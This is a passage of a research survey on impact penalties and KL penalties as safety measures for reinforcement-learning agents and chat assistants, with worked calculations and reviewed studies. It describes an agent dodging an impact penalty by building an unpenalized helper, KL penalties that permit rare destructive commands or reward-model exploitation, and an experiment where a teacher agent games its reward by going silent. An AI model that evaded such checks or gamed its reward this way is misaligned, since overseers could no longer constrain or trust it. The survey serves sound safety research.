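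Turner and colleagues could not fully explain this, or why one reward was enough. They suspected that destroying a pattern lowers the achievable value of most rewards, so almost any one of them could be used to detect the damage. They also noticed that AUP learned faster than PPO once the penalty began, and wondered whether the penalty was giving the agent hints about the task. If so, some of the good results have little to do with preserving abilities.

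### What AUP still needed

The SafeLife experiment dropped three requirements that make impact penalties look impractical outside toy problems: a list of states, a hand-written auxiliary reward, and a perfect model of the game. Networks replaced the tables, and the agent used its learned Q-values to compare one action with one no-op. However, this is the version without foresight, which had failed to leave the off switch alone in 2019. None of the four SafeLife tasks contains an off switch, so the experiment left open whether this version can handle delayed effects.

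The agent still needed a no-op, and SafeLife has a harmless one. It also needed somewhere to practise, since it took more than a million steps before the penalty applied. In SafeLife, any damage it did during those steps disappeared when the next level began. Turner and colleagues warned that AUP restrains only the behaviour an agent ends up learning, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training. They had in mind uses such as robots that can train in a simulator first.

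They left two further problems to future work. Some environments lack a no-op action, and an agent may affect distant things that its auxiliary Q-values don't reflect.

### Doubts and replies, 2019 to 2021

In 2019 Turner asked other alignment researchers why many of them expected little from impact measures. Some replied that nobody can tell a small effect from a large one without knowing what people value. Others had more technical objections.

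#### Air molecules and butterflies

Krakovna's main worry was that, outside a grid world, a random reward function would mostly depend on irrelevant physical details such as heat and the positions of air molecules. AUP would then mostly protect particular arrangements of air. A designer could prevent this by giving the agent less detailed observations, but the agent might then also fail to detect a poisonous gas.

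Turner answered that AUP concerns what the agent is able to do, rather than how the world is arranged. Energy, equipment and freedom to act help with nearly every reward, however arbitrary, so an action that greatly increases or reduces the agent's power should change nearly all the Q-values. As an extreme case, he proposed using a single auxiliary reward that equals 1 as long as the agent is switched on. Krakovna accepted that air molecules would not dominate that reward. However, it would do little to protect a vase, since a robot can stay switched on just as well after breaking it.

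Krakovna preferred auxiliary rewards that cover a broad sample of what people care about. Such a measure would depend on human values, but she thought that was acceptable as long as it was easier to build than a complete account of those values. Turner and colleagues described a similar idea in their 2019 paper. A designer could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and reuse the Q-values from those jobs as the penalty for a more ambitious one.

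The SafeLife results partly support Krakovna's worry. The random combination of pixels reduced side effects only slightly in three of the four tasks, and the learned encoding did better. Random rewards seem to need to be based on a sensible description of the world.

She raised a related problem about unpredictable consequences. If someone takes a different route to work, different people may eventually be born, so strictly speaking no action has a low impact. People deal with this by holding each other responsible only for effects they could easily predict. But a penalty that ignores unpredictable effects may give an agent a reason to cause harm in unpredictable ways.

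Lindner and colleagues described how a high penalty makes an agent stand still in a chaotic environment, where almost any action leads to a very different future. If the designer lowers the penalty weight λ until the agent moves, the penalty no longer distinguishes a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. Making the agent worse at prediction is a poor remedy, since it has to predict side effects to avoid them. Lindner and colleagues took up an earlier suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare probabilities instead of single futures. If the weather is equally likely to turn bad whether or not the agent acts, the agent receives no penalty for it. As far as they knew, nobody had built such a penalty.

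AUP reduced side effects in append-spawn, where cells appear at random and disturbances spread, so it can work despite a moderate amount of chaos. Krakovna had said that tests beyond grid worlds would be the best way to learn whether her concerns were decisive. SafeLife was such a test, but it is far simpler than a chaotic system like the weather.

#### Helpers that escape the penalty

AUP measures what one particular agent can achieve. The February 2020 forum post *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* describes how an agent could use this to get around the penalty by building a second agent that has the same task but has no penalty of its own.

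In the example, a robot has to press a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Teleporters line the corridor, and a robot that reaches one can jump anywhere from then on. The designer wants to prevent this gain in power, so the auxiliary reward is given for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter, and its auxiliary Q-value rises if it moves closer and falls if it moves away. To keep the penalty low, it zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter.

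The penalty works so far, but the robot can also stay where it is and build a helper from nearby materials. Its own distance from the teleporter does not change, so it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing forever, which also incurs no penalty, while the helper walks to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button. Penalizing gains as well as losses does not prevent this, because the helper can promise to carry the first robot to the red button if it ever asks, after just the right delay to keep the auxiliary Q-value unchanged.

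Turner accepted the problem and called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open challenge for impact measures. People still disagreed about how often an agent could exploit this gap. Building a helper takes many steps, and some of them might change the auxiliary Q-values enough to trigger the penalty. Nobody had proved whether an agent could always avoid this. The objection doesn't apply to SafeLife, where the agent can't build another agent, but it is serious for the very capable systems Turner had in mind in 2018.

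#### The choice of λ

The 2019 grids gave some support to the usual practice of starting with a high λ and lowering it, but in SafeLife the useful range was narrow. A final value of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and above that it stopped moving. The researchers tuned their settings only on append-still-easy and then used them for all four tasks. It is encouraging that the settings worked at all on the other three, but the tasks were closely related.

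Lindner and colleagues pointed out that λ also has to convert units, because the task reward and the deviation may measure different things. They suggested relating λ to a limit on deviation. The best behaviour under a given λ is also the best behaviour under some fixed limit, and a designer may find it easier to specify that limit than to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a later approach that adjusts λ while the system runs and gives guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

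AUP can reduce performance even when λ is well chosen. Turner and colleagues expected that developers under competitive pressure may be tempted to do without AUP where it lowers the reward, as in append-still.

#### Problems open in 2021

Lindner and colleagues also thought nobody had solved offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues had proposed rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, but Lindner and colleagues had three objections. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be large enough to make it ignore the damage that comes with the finished task. Second, many tasks have no point at which they are done. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off.

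They proposed using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. If the task is to save a vase, the intact vase follows from the goal, so the agent should leave it intact. The agent opened the front door only as a step toward the goal, so it should close the door again. This works if the task has a definite goal and someone has the graph. They did not know how to extend it to other tasks.

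Delayed effects were also a problem, because the planning agents of 2019 assumed that they would do nothing after the action under consideration. Lindner and colleagues gave the example of an agent planning a jump. The simulation leaves out what the agent would do to land properly, so a safe jump looks dangerous. They suggested simulating what the agent would actually do next, but did not test this.

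A designer who wants AUP to distinguish good effects from bad ones can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what matters, but those rewards can be wrong in the same way as the original reward. Lindner and colleagues therefore also considered having the agent ask the designer before going ahead when the penalty is high, instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward.

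## Both formulas applied to a chat assistant

AUP reduced side effects in a game with billions of states, so the number of possible conversations can't be the whole reason developers left impact penalties out of chat assistants. A conversation also fits the definition of an MDP. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the usual formulation, given in *From r to Q* (2024), the state is all the text so far, including the user's message, and an action is the choice of the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, with no randomness. *Hista and Numca* (2026) adds that a reply finishes with a special end token or at a length limit, the discount factor is 1, and the only reward comes at the end.

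This MDP is complete. The next state depends only on the present state and action, because the present state contains the whole history. Every token has a Q-value, and one can compute both penalties exactly on a small enough example. The problem is what the penalties measure. The two calculations below are illustrations and don't come from published experiments.

### Fifteen transcripts

Suppose an assistant has a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no", and can write at most three tokens. There are 15 possible transcripts: one empty, two with one token, four with two and eight with three. The no-op leaves the transcript unchanged and doesn't count toward the three-token limit. A transcript is reachable if the assistant can still produce it by adding tokens.

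The empty transcript can grow into any of the 15. Once the assistant has written "yes", it can reach only the transcripts that begin with "yes". There are 7 of these, counting the one it has just written, so it has lost 8. If it had written "no", it would also have lost 8. With the stepwise baseline, which compares each token with a single no-op, relative reachability gives these values:

| Token | Reachable before | Reachable after | Penalty |
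|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 7 | 8/15 |
| Second | 7 | 3 | 4/15 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 2/15 |

The penalty depends on a token's position, not its meaning. If a user asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together, "yes" and "no" receive the same penalty. The three penalties add up to 14/15 for every full-length reply, so subtracting λ times this total from each score does not change the ranking of these replies, whatever the value of λ.

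Other versions of the measure don't distinguish the two tokens either. With the empty transcript as the baseline, the penalties are 8/15, 12/15 and 14/15 for either token. Discounting or adding a penalty on gains changes the numbers, but the two tokens still get equal penalties because the branch after "yes" has the same shape as the branch after "no". Inaction rollouts make no difference, because a transcript doesn't change while nobody writes.

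A real assistant can also end its reply early. Adding an end token to the example raises the number of transcripts to 22. Ending the reply at once rules out 21 of them. A three-token reply rules out 12, then 6, then 3, for the same total of 21. Under the stepwise baseline, ending at once therefore incurs the same total penalty as the longest reply. With the empty transcript as the baseline, the penalty applies again at every step, which gives the assistant a reason to be brief, but this incentive still concerns only length.

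With a larger vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, choosing the first token rules out about 99.998 percent of everything the assistant could have written. Nearly the whole stepwise penalty therefore falls on that token, and it is the same whether the reply opens with "The" or "A".

*Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) traces this to text generation being history-injective, which means that only one history leads to each state. The states therefore form a tree, and no state recurs. An assistant can write "I was wrong about that", but the mistake stays in the transcript. By contrast, a robot arm can reach the same position by many motions, and the robot in the grid world can leave a square and come back.

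Relative reachability was useful in the Box world because it penalized pushing a box into a corner, where it got stuck, more than pushing it somewhere the agent could still move it. In a transcript, every token is as irreversible as any other token that could have taken its place, so the formula can't distinguish between them. Giving the model tools does not fix this. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* points out that the states still form a tree when the environment inserts its own text, such as tool output, even if that output is random, as long as the transcript records it. A designer who wants to distinguish a deleted file from a moved one has to look at the files themselves.

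### Random rewards for finished replies

AUP measures how much each action changes the best score the agent could get on some auxiliary rewards. The obvious way to adapt the 2019 experiments to a chat assistant is to give every finished transcript a random reward between 0 and 1. The value of an unfinished transcript is then the highest reward among the finished transcripts it can still become.

In the two-token example, the eight full-length transcripts count as finished. The highest of n such random numbers is n/(n + 1) on average, so the empty transcript has an average value of 8/9, or about 0.89. The number of finished transcripts still reachable falls to four after one token, two after two tokens and one after three, so the average value falls to 0.80, 0.67 and 0.50. In the simplified form used for SafeLife, the expected penalties for the three tokens are 0.09, 0.13 and 0.17. With a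 single random reward, the penalty is larger for either "yes" or "no", depending on which branch contains the highest number, but the average penalty is the same for both.

With a real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an early "yes" and an early "no" both incur practically no penalty. When ten tokens remain, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible endings, and the best scores so close to 1 that no ordinary computer could register the difference. The last token incurs almost the entire penalty, about 0.5, because it replaces a choice among 50,000 endings with one random number.

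The penalties for a whole reply add up to something simple. Each token only narrows the choice, so the value never rises, and the sum of all the drops is

(best score available at the start) − (score of the finished reply)

The first term is the same for every reply to a given message, so with random auxiliary rewards, AUP amounts to subtracting an arbitrary number from each reply's reward. With 30 auxiliary rewards, the differences between replies mostly average out, and the penalty is roughly 0.5 for every reply.

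In SafeLife, a learned encoding worked better than random pixels, so a designer might try auxiliary rewards that reflect what a text means, such as a score for medical accuracy. The same sum applies, and subtracting λ times that sum has the same effect as adding λ times the accuracy score to the task reward. The penalty would then depend on meaning, but only because the designer had written a second task reward. It would not depend on preserving options, since an assistant that has written "Yes, that's safe" can still continue with "for most people, but not for you".

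*CPGD* (2025) describes a coarser formulation of reinforcement learning on language models alongside the token version. The whole reply is one action, the state is only the prompt, and the episode ends after one step. No further states can be reached, so relative reachability is the same for every reply. AUP compares the reply's auxiliary score with that of the no-op, so its penalty depends on which reply counts as doing nothing.

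*State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) takes a different approach. It argues that language environments don't supply the objects that MDP analysis requires, such as a mapping from observations to states and a condition for when the task is finished. It proposes a procedure that builds these objects by checking the outcome of each step, so that methods that are ill-posed on raw histories become well-posed on the checked states. This seems reasonable for a task whose progress a program can verify. But when someone asks a chat assistant for advice, most of what matters happens after the reply, where no program can check it.

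### Four candidates for doing nothing

So far the no-op has left the transcript unchanged, which keeps the arithmetic simple. But a user who has sent a message will do something next even if no answer comes. Krakovna and colleagues noted that inaction can mean either that nobody ever turns the system on, as Armstrong and Levinstein imagined, or that the agent is present and always takes the no-op, which is the version Krakovna and colleagues used. The difference matters in a chat because a silent assistant leaves the user waiting, while a user who never had an assistant would have asked somebody else.

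Suppose a student at the cinema suddenly gets an extremely severe headache and asks a chat assistant what to do. He may have a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and should get emergency care. If the deviation measure can somehow register what he does next, the penalty depends on the baseline.

An empty reply is the closest equivalent to a robot standing still. If the student would go home to bed after an empty reply, advice to go to hospital changes his evening most and gets the largest penalty, while "Headaches are very common" gets almost none. This is the same problem as with the car on the highway.

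A refusal has effects of its own, though it may seem a more natural baseline because assistants already give refusals. Someone in a mental health crisis who reads "I can't help with that" may conclude that nobody can. If the refusal is the baseline, the formula assigns zero deviation to this harm and a positive deviation to every useful answer. With a high enough λ, the assistant refuses everything, much as the cooking robot stood still.

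The developer could also use the reply of a reference model, such as an earlier version of the same assistant, as the baseline. This is practical because a computer can produce such a reply for any question, and training from human feedback already uses a reference model, though in a different way. The penalty then applies to whatever the reference model would not have written. If that model tells the student to lie down in a dark room, the assistant is penalized for giving the correct advice. The baseline may also change from one attempt to the next, because language models usually pick their tokens partly at random.

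The last candidate for the baseline is what the user would have done without the assistant. The student might have searched the web, asked the friends sitting next to him, or gone to bed. This is closest to what the inaction baseline was meant to capture, but the penalty for the same sentence then depends on what each reader would otherwise have done. Telling the student to go to hospital is a large deviation if he would have gone to bed, but changes nothing if his friends would have called an ambulance. In that second case, telling him to lie down in a dark room is the large deviation. The developer can't observe what would have happened, and the size of the deviation doesn't measure whether it was for the better.

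*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises this last baseline. It adds to the MDP a separate set of transition probabilities for a world in which nobody deploys the agent, so the agent doesn't need a no-op. Performance is detrimental if it falls below the value of that world. The hospital advice is not detrimental by this standard, because it leaves the student better off than he would have been alone. But the standard uses the designer's true preferences to value both worlds, so it is a tool for theoretical analysis.

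### Effects on what people believe

The tokens affect the student's headache only through what he believes after reading them and what he then does. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in what people or other agents know or believe that the AI system's objective did not explicitly specify. Reward functions in an MDP usually depend on the state of the environment and not on beliefs, so a system can change beliefs in harmful ways for the same reason that the robot breaks the vase.

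Klassen and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can affect what people believe or know. It can create false beliefs by telling people something untrue, by doing something they misinterpret, or by changing the world without their noticing. It can cause ignorance, for instance by moving things to places nobody knows about. It can also do harm by creating true beliefs. For example, Bob thinks the mall is closed until his virtual assistant correctly tells him it is open. He then goes there during a pandemic and gets infected, which making the assistant more accurate would not prevent.

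They also showed that a penalty can cover some of these effects. They did not build on relative reachability or AUP, because both measure what the agent itself can still do. A robot that has moved the dishes can find them again, so its own abilities have hardly changed, although the person who wants a plate now looks in the wrong cupboard. Klassen and colleagues instead gave the robot an extra reward at the end of its task, proportional to

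E[V(h, s)]

Here s is the state in which the robot leaves the kitchen, and h is everything the human has observed. V(h, s) is the total reward the human can expect from that point on. It depends on both because h determines what the human will do, and the results of those actions depend on s. E averages over the goals and habits the human might have.

They tested this in a small simulated kitchen, where the robot cooks a meal and leaves before the human comes in. The human can't see into closed cupboards. The table shows how many points the human lost because of the robot's behaviour. In the middle column, the robot also took the human into account, but treated the human as able to see everything.

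| Situation | Ordinary reward | Human assumed to see everything | Reward with V(h, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Human needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Human needs the dishes but checks only one cupboard | task fails | 0 | 0 |
| Robot's shortest path knocks over a wet-floor sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard reveals expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the first three situations, the robot with the full reward put everything back where the human expected it and lost 4 points by doing so. It also walked around the sign and closed the cupboard door.

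These experiments demonstrate the idea but don't test it very hard. Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand and weighted the human's expected reward about four times as heavily as the robot's own. The method also gives the robot no reason to avoid false beliefs unless they lower the human's reward. The researchers acknowledge that a more realistic setting would include many people with conflicting goals, and that some false beliefs are socially acceptable, such as a child's belief in the tooth fairy.

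The formula does show what a chat assistant would need. In the student's case, s includes the bleed and h is the conversation. The assistant can't act on s directly, so it can affect him only through h. "Lie down in a dark room" and "go to hospital" are about the same length but differ enormously in V(h, s). To compute that difference, a developer would need a model of how the student interprets the reply, whether he follows it, and what happens to him if he does. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) likewise holds that AI agents' effect on others is what matters for ethics and safety, whether or not the agents have justified beliefs.

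### A control group as the baseline

Researchers can measure effects on readers by withholding the assistant from some of them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues did this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including the student's headache, and agreed where the right course of action for each fell on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

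Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group with no assigned model. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each group gave 600 responses.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when given the full scenario directly, but people who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and about 43 percent of all participants chose correctly.

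In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many users did not include it in their final answer. So even a perfect score for the text of a reply would have been a poor measure of its effect.

The control group is a real inaction baseline, corresponding to the user working without the assistant. It shows what people believed and decided without an assigned model, which nobody could have calculated from the models. The participants were acting out a scenario and the models date from 2024, so the percentages may differ for people with real symptoms and current assistants.

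However, this baseline is a group average. Each participant saw a given scenario either with a model or without one, so the comparison doesn't give a value for an individual reply or token. A developer who wanted to train an assistant on this comparison would need to run a new trial each time training changed the assistant.

Large effects on individuals can also cancel out in the average. Two users in the study sent almost the same description of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. If the first would otherwise have gone to hospital and the second would have stayed at home, the assistant changed both decisions, but the same number of people go to hospital as would have without it, so an impact penalty based on the group average would be zero.

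Simulated users would be a cheaper way to get a baseline for each reply. Klassen and colleagues suggested that a sufficiently advanced language model might be able to predict what people would believe in a given situation. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated users played by a language model. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results varied differently and correlated only weakly with those of real users. Better models may narrow that gap, but someone would have to check the simulated users against real people before using them as a baseline.

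Slower effects are even harder to attribute to a single reply. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had participants talk to a chatbot every day for 28 days, and asked them before and after whether they would take personal issues to an AI or a human. If a participant's answer changed, no single sentence in the four weeks of conversation would be the cause.

### Side effects inside a rewritten text

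When a user asks an assistant to change a text, the changes to that text can be measured without a reader. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to rewrite passages, for example to make them harder to read, and measured what else changed. The paper took the term "side effects" from Amodei and colleagues.

Each text had four scores between 0 and 1, for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, all computed by fixed rules. Reading difficulty, for instance, depends on words per sentence and syllables per word. The main test used 64 source texts from news articles, social media, novels and plot summaries, with 32 requests for each text, or 2,048 in total. Each request named three of the four properties, and the fourth was supposed to stay the same.

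The deviation measure treats the request as an arrow from the source text to the text the user wants, and the rewrite as another arrow from the same starting point. The side-effect score is the length of the part of the second arrow at right angles to the first, divided by the second arrow's full length. Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, but the model raises both by 0.3. The text has moved by √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, and the unrequested change in formality is 0.3, so the score is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71. A second score, miscalibration, divides the remaining error in the requested direction by the size of the request. Reading difficulty rose by 0.1 too little, so this score is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

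That example is close to the best result in the main test. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median side-effect score of any model, at 0.718. Larger and newer models came closer to the requested amount of change but had about the same side effects. The score is somewhat strict when a request names three properties, because changing the right three in the wrong proportions also counts as sideways movement. But Chang and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked at two properties alone. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, the models tended to make it more formal as well.

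Telling the model not to change anything else did not solve the problem. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one helped more. With four attempts, a model with 8 billion parameters reached a median score of 0.673, better than any model's score with one attempt. Further improvement was slow, and doubling the number of attempts reduced the median distance from the request by at most 0.031.

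They then trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with the distance from the request as a negative reward. For simplicity, they used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request named one of the two. The table gives mean values on texts the model had not trained on. Because this task is easier, the side-effect scores are not comparable with the 0.718 above.

| Model | Distance from request | Miscalibration | Side effects |
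|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full distance | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

(The running text of the paper gives 0.121 for side effects after training, which the table lists as the value for the best of 128 attempts.)

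The untrained model's low score for side effects is partly misleading, because the model returned the source text unchanged for 135 of the 1,024 requests. Copying is the no-op of this task, so it has no side effects. After training on the full distance, the model stopped copying and came much closer to what the user had asked for, while its side effects stayed at about the same level. Training on side effects alone nearly eliminated them but left the rewrites further from the request than they were before training.

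In this narrow task, a language model met all five requirements of an impact penalty. The state was a handful of numbers, the source text was the baseline, the deviation measure was a short formula, the distance fixed how heavily side effects counted, and reinforcement learning used the result. None of this required a tree of transcripts or a model of the reader, because Chang and colleagues had decided in advance which properties of a text to track. If a model rewriting a leaflet changed "take two tablets" to "take nine tablets", reading difficulty, formality and length would stay the same, so the penalty would not reflect the error.

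## The KL penalty in chat assistant training

Developers trained chat assistants with a KL penalty, whose formula has the same outward form as an impact penalty. It lowers the reward as a model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used it to train language models on human judgments, and OpenAI kept it for InstructGPT. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) report in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that some earlier work had used the same objective under the name "conservative fine-tuning".

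### Baseline, deviation measure and weight

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective roughly as follows, averaged over users' messages x and the model's replies y:

r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the score from a reward model, a network trained on people's judgments to predict how much they would like a reply. π is the set of probabilities that the model in training gives to each possible reply, and π_ref is the set given by the reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The reference model is the baseline, the KL divergence is the deviation measure, and λ is the penalty weight, which papers on language models usually write as β.

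The KL divergence between two sets of probabilities P and Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y))

The sum runs over all possible replies, is measured in nats, and is 0 if P and Q agree on every reply. There are too many possible replies to compute it exactly, so the training program estimates it from the replies the model writes. For each token, the program subtracts λ(ln π − ln π_ref) from the reward, and at the end of the reply it adds the reward model's score.

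The KL penalty meets all five requirements for an impact penalty and takes little computation. The state is the text so far, and the reference model supplies a baseline for any message. The training program doesn't need a no-op, a reply chosen to stand for doing nothing, because it compares the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to the actual reply.

### What developers wanted from it

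*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* lists several purposes for the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the model's output varied and within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. A reward model learns from a limited sample of text, so its scores become unreliable on text far from that sample, and reinforcement learning tends to find bad text that scores highly. In tasks where people judged only style, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

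Korbak and colleagues concentrate on variety. If a user asks for a poem about the sea, a model that maximises reward alone should learn to write the single highest-scoring poem every time. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best possible model has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model writes reply A 90 percent of the time and reply B 10 percent of the time, and B scores 1 point higher. B's share rises to 23 percent with λ at 1, to 45 percent with λ at 0.5, and to more than 99.9 percent with λ at 0.1.

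This is the formula for Bayesian inference, which revises a starting estimate (the prior) using evidence. The reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same result to whole sequences of an agent's steps. On this Bayesian reading, the reference model is a first guess at what good text looks like, whereas an impact penalty's baseline is a state of the world that the agent is supposed to leave alone.

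The penalty's effect on exploitation of the reward model is less clear. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports an earlier finding that models trained with an explicit KL penalty got higher reward-model scores at the same distance from the reference, but were no better on the quality the scores were supposed to measure. Stopping the training early did about as well. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty doesn't help if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few replies have enormously inflated scores. The model can then raise its average score a lot by giving such replies a small probability, which adds little to the penalty.

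### Why it does not measure impact

Suppose a language model agent runs a destructive command 1 percent of the time, and training raises this to 2 percent. If its other options keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence is

0.02 · ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.004 nats

Now suppose that a model opens 10 percent of its replies with "Certainly", and training raises this to 99 percent:

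0.99 · ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.90) ≈ 2.2 nats

The KL penalty for the harmless word is nearly 570 times as large as the penalty for the destructive command. The penalty is also small for larger increases in destructive behaviour. If the reference model runs the command once in a million times and the trained model runs it once in a hundred, the penalty is about 0.08 nats.

The formula contains only probabilities, so swapping the command and the word would not change any of these numbers. The penalty also does not distinguish improvement from deterioration. Lowering the rate of the destructive command from 2 percent to 1 percent incurs a penalty of about 0.003 nats, almost as much as raising it from 1 percent to 2 percent. If the reference model already runs the command half the time, a trained model that does the same incurs no penalty.

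The weight on the KL penalty makes it smaller still. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value in training where a program checks the answers, and treats a weight of 1 as a stress test. At 0.04, raising the probability of the destructive command from 1 to 2 percent lowers the reward by 0.00016 points. If a finished task earns 1 point and the command raises the success rate by even a tenth of a percentage point, training will favour the command.

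A KL penalty can still prevent damage indirectly. If the reference model almost never destroys anything, a model that stays close enough to it won't either. Whether this works depends on how close the model has to stay, and on how well the reference model represents behaviour that people trust.

### Imitating people who would never do it

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, doubt that the KL penalty would work for a very capable agent. A pretrained language model imitates the people who wrote its training text. Where it has seen little evidence, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that those people would never take, so it assigns those actions some probability. An agent can then take them while staying close to the imitator. Its KL divergence from the people may be infinite even if its divergence from the imitator is only a few nats.

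Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any explanation that fits the data so far, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and from then on predicts that people will maximise the agent's reward. Past data cannot distinguish the two, so if the second takes Δ more bits to write down, the imitator must give it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. The agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximising reward, which adds only about Δ bits in total to its KL divergence from the imitator.

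More training data hardly helps, because it only slightly increases the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened. The theorem is about an idealised imitator and an agent clever enough to exploit it. Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show exactly this failure.

They did find a milder version in an experiment. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played a student, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. For each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive another network rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty with a constant weight, but it either had no effect on the agent or kept it from learning anything. Designers of impact penalties had the same difficulty with λ. The researchers then gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for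 the whole conversation.

When allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Only the first few empty turns added much to the KL divergence, because after them the base model itself predicted more empty turns. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently.

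When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7 percent of cases and over the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7 percent. A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough for a model to always do something the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent when a student says, for instance, that they didn't want to bother anyone.

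The reward was crude, and a condescending silence is far less serious than a catastrophe. The agent also did less harm with the smaller budget, so a tight limit does restrain it. But an impact penalty with the empty reply as its baseline would have done worse here, because it would have counted the teacher's silence as perfectly safe.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of human behavior that is still plausible. If people would never do something under any one of these explanations, the agent can't do it. When the explanations disagree too much, the agent asks a person for help. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model.

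### Actions and the states they lead to

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found a different weakness. The KL penalty compares what two models do in a given state, but the damage may depend on which states they reach. The paper therefore compared penalties on actions with penalties on the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state or state-action pair.

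Their proof that penalties on actions can fail uses a small world with a good state and a bad state that the agent can never leave. The base policy moves from the good state to the bad one with probability 1 − γ at each step, and a second policy does so twice as often. With γ at 0.99, the probabilities are 1 and 2 percent, the same as for the destructive command. The action penalty averages about 0.001 nats per step. Of the time spent in these two states, the share spent in the bad one rises from a half to two thirds. The divergence between those shares is about 0.06 nats, some 40 times the action penalty. For any fixed penalty on actions of this general kind, there is a γ close enough to 1 that the penalty fails to prevent the change.

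A penalty on occupancy does give a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the reward the designer wrote (the proxy) and the true reward, measured on the base policy's behaviour. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both improvements are measured in standard deviations. χ² is a divergence between the two occupancy measures, and it grows much faster than KL when a policy does something the base policy rarely does. If r is 0.8, the proxy improvement is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

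Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in four simulations and on a chat assistant. In the blood glucose simulation, the proxy reward favors cheap treatment, while the true reward measures the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For the chat assistant, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

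| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
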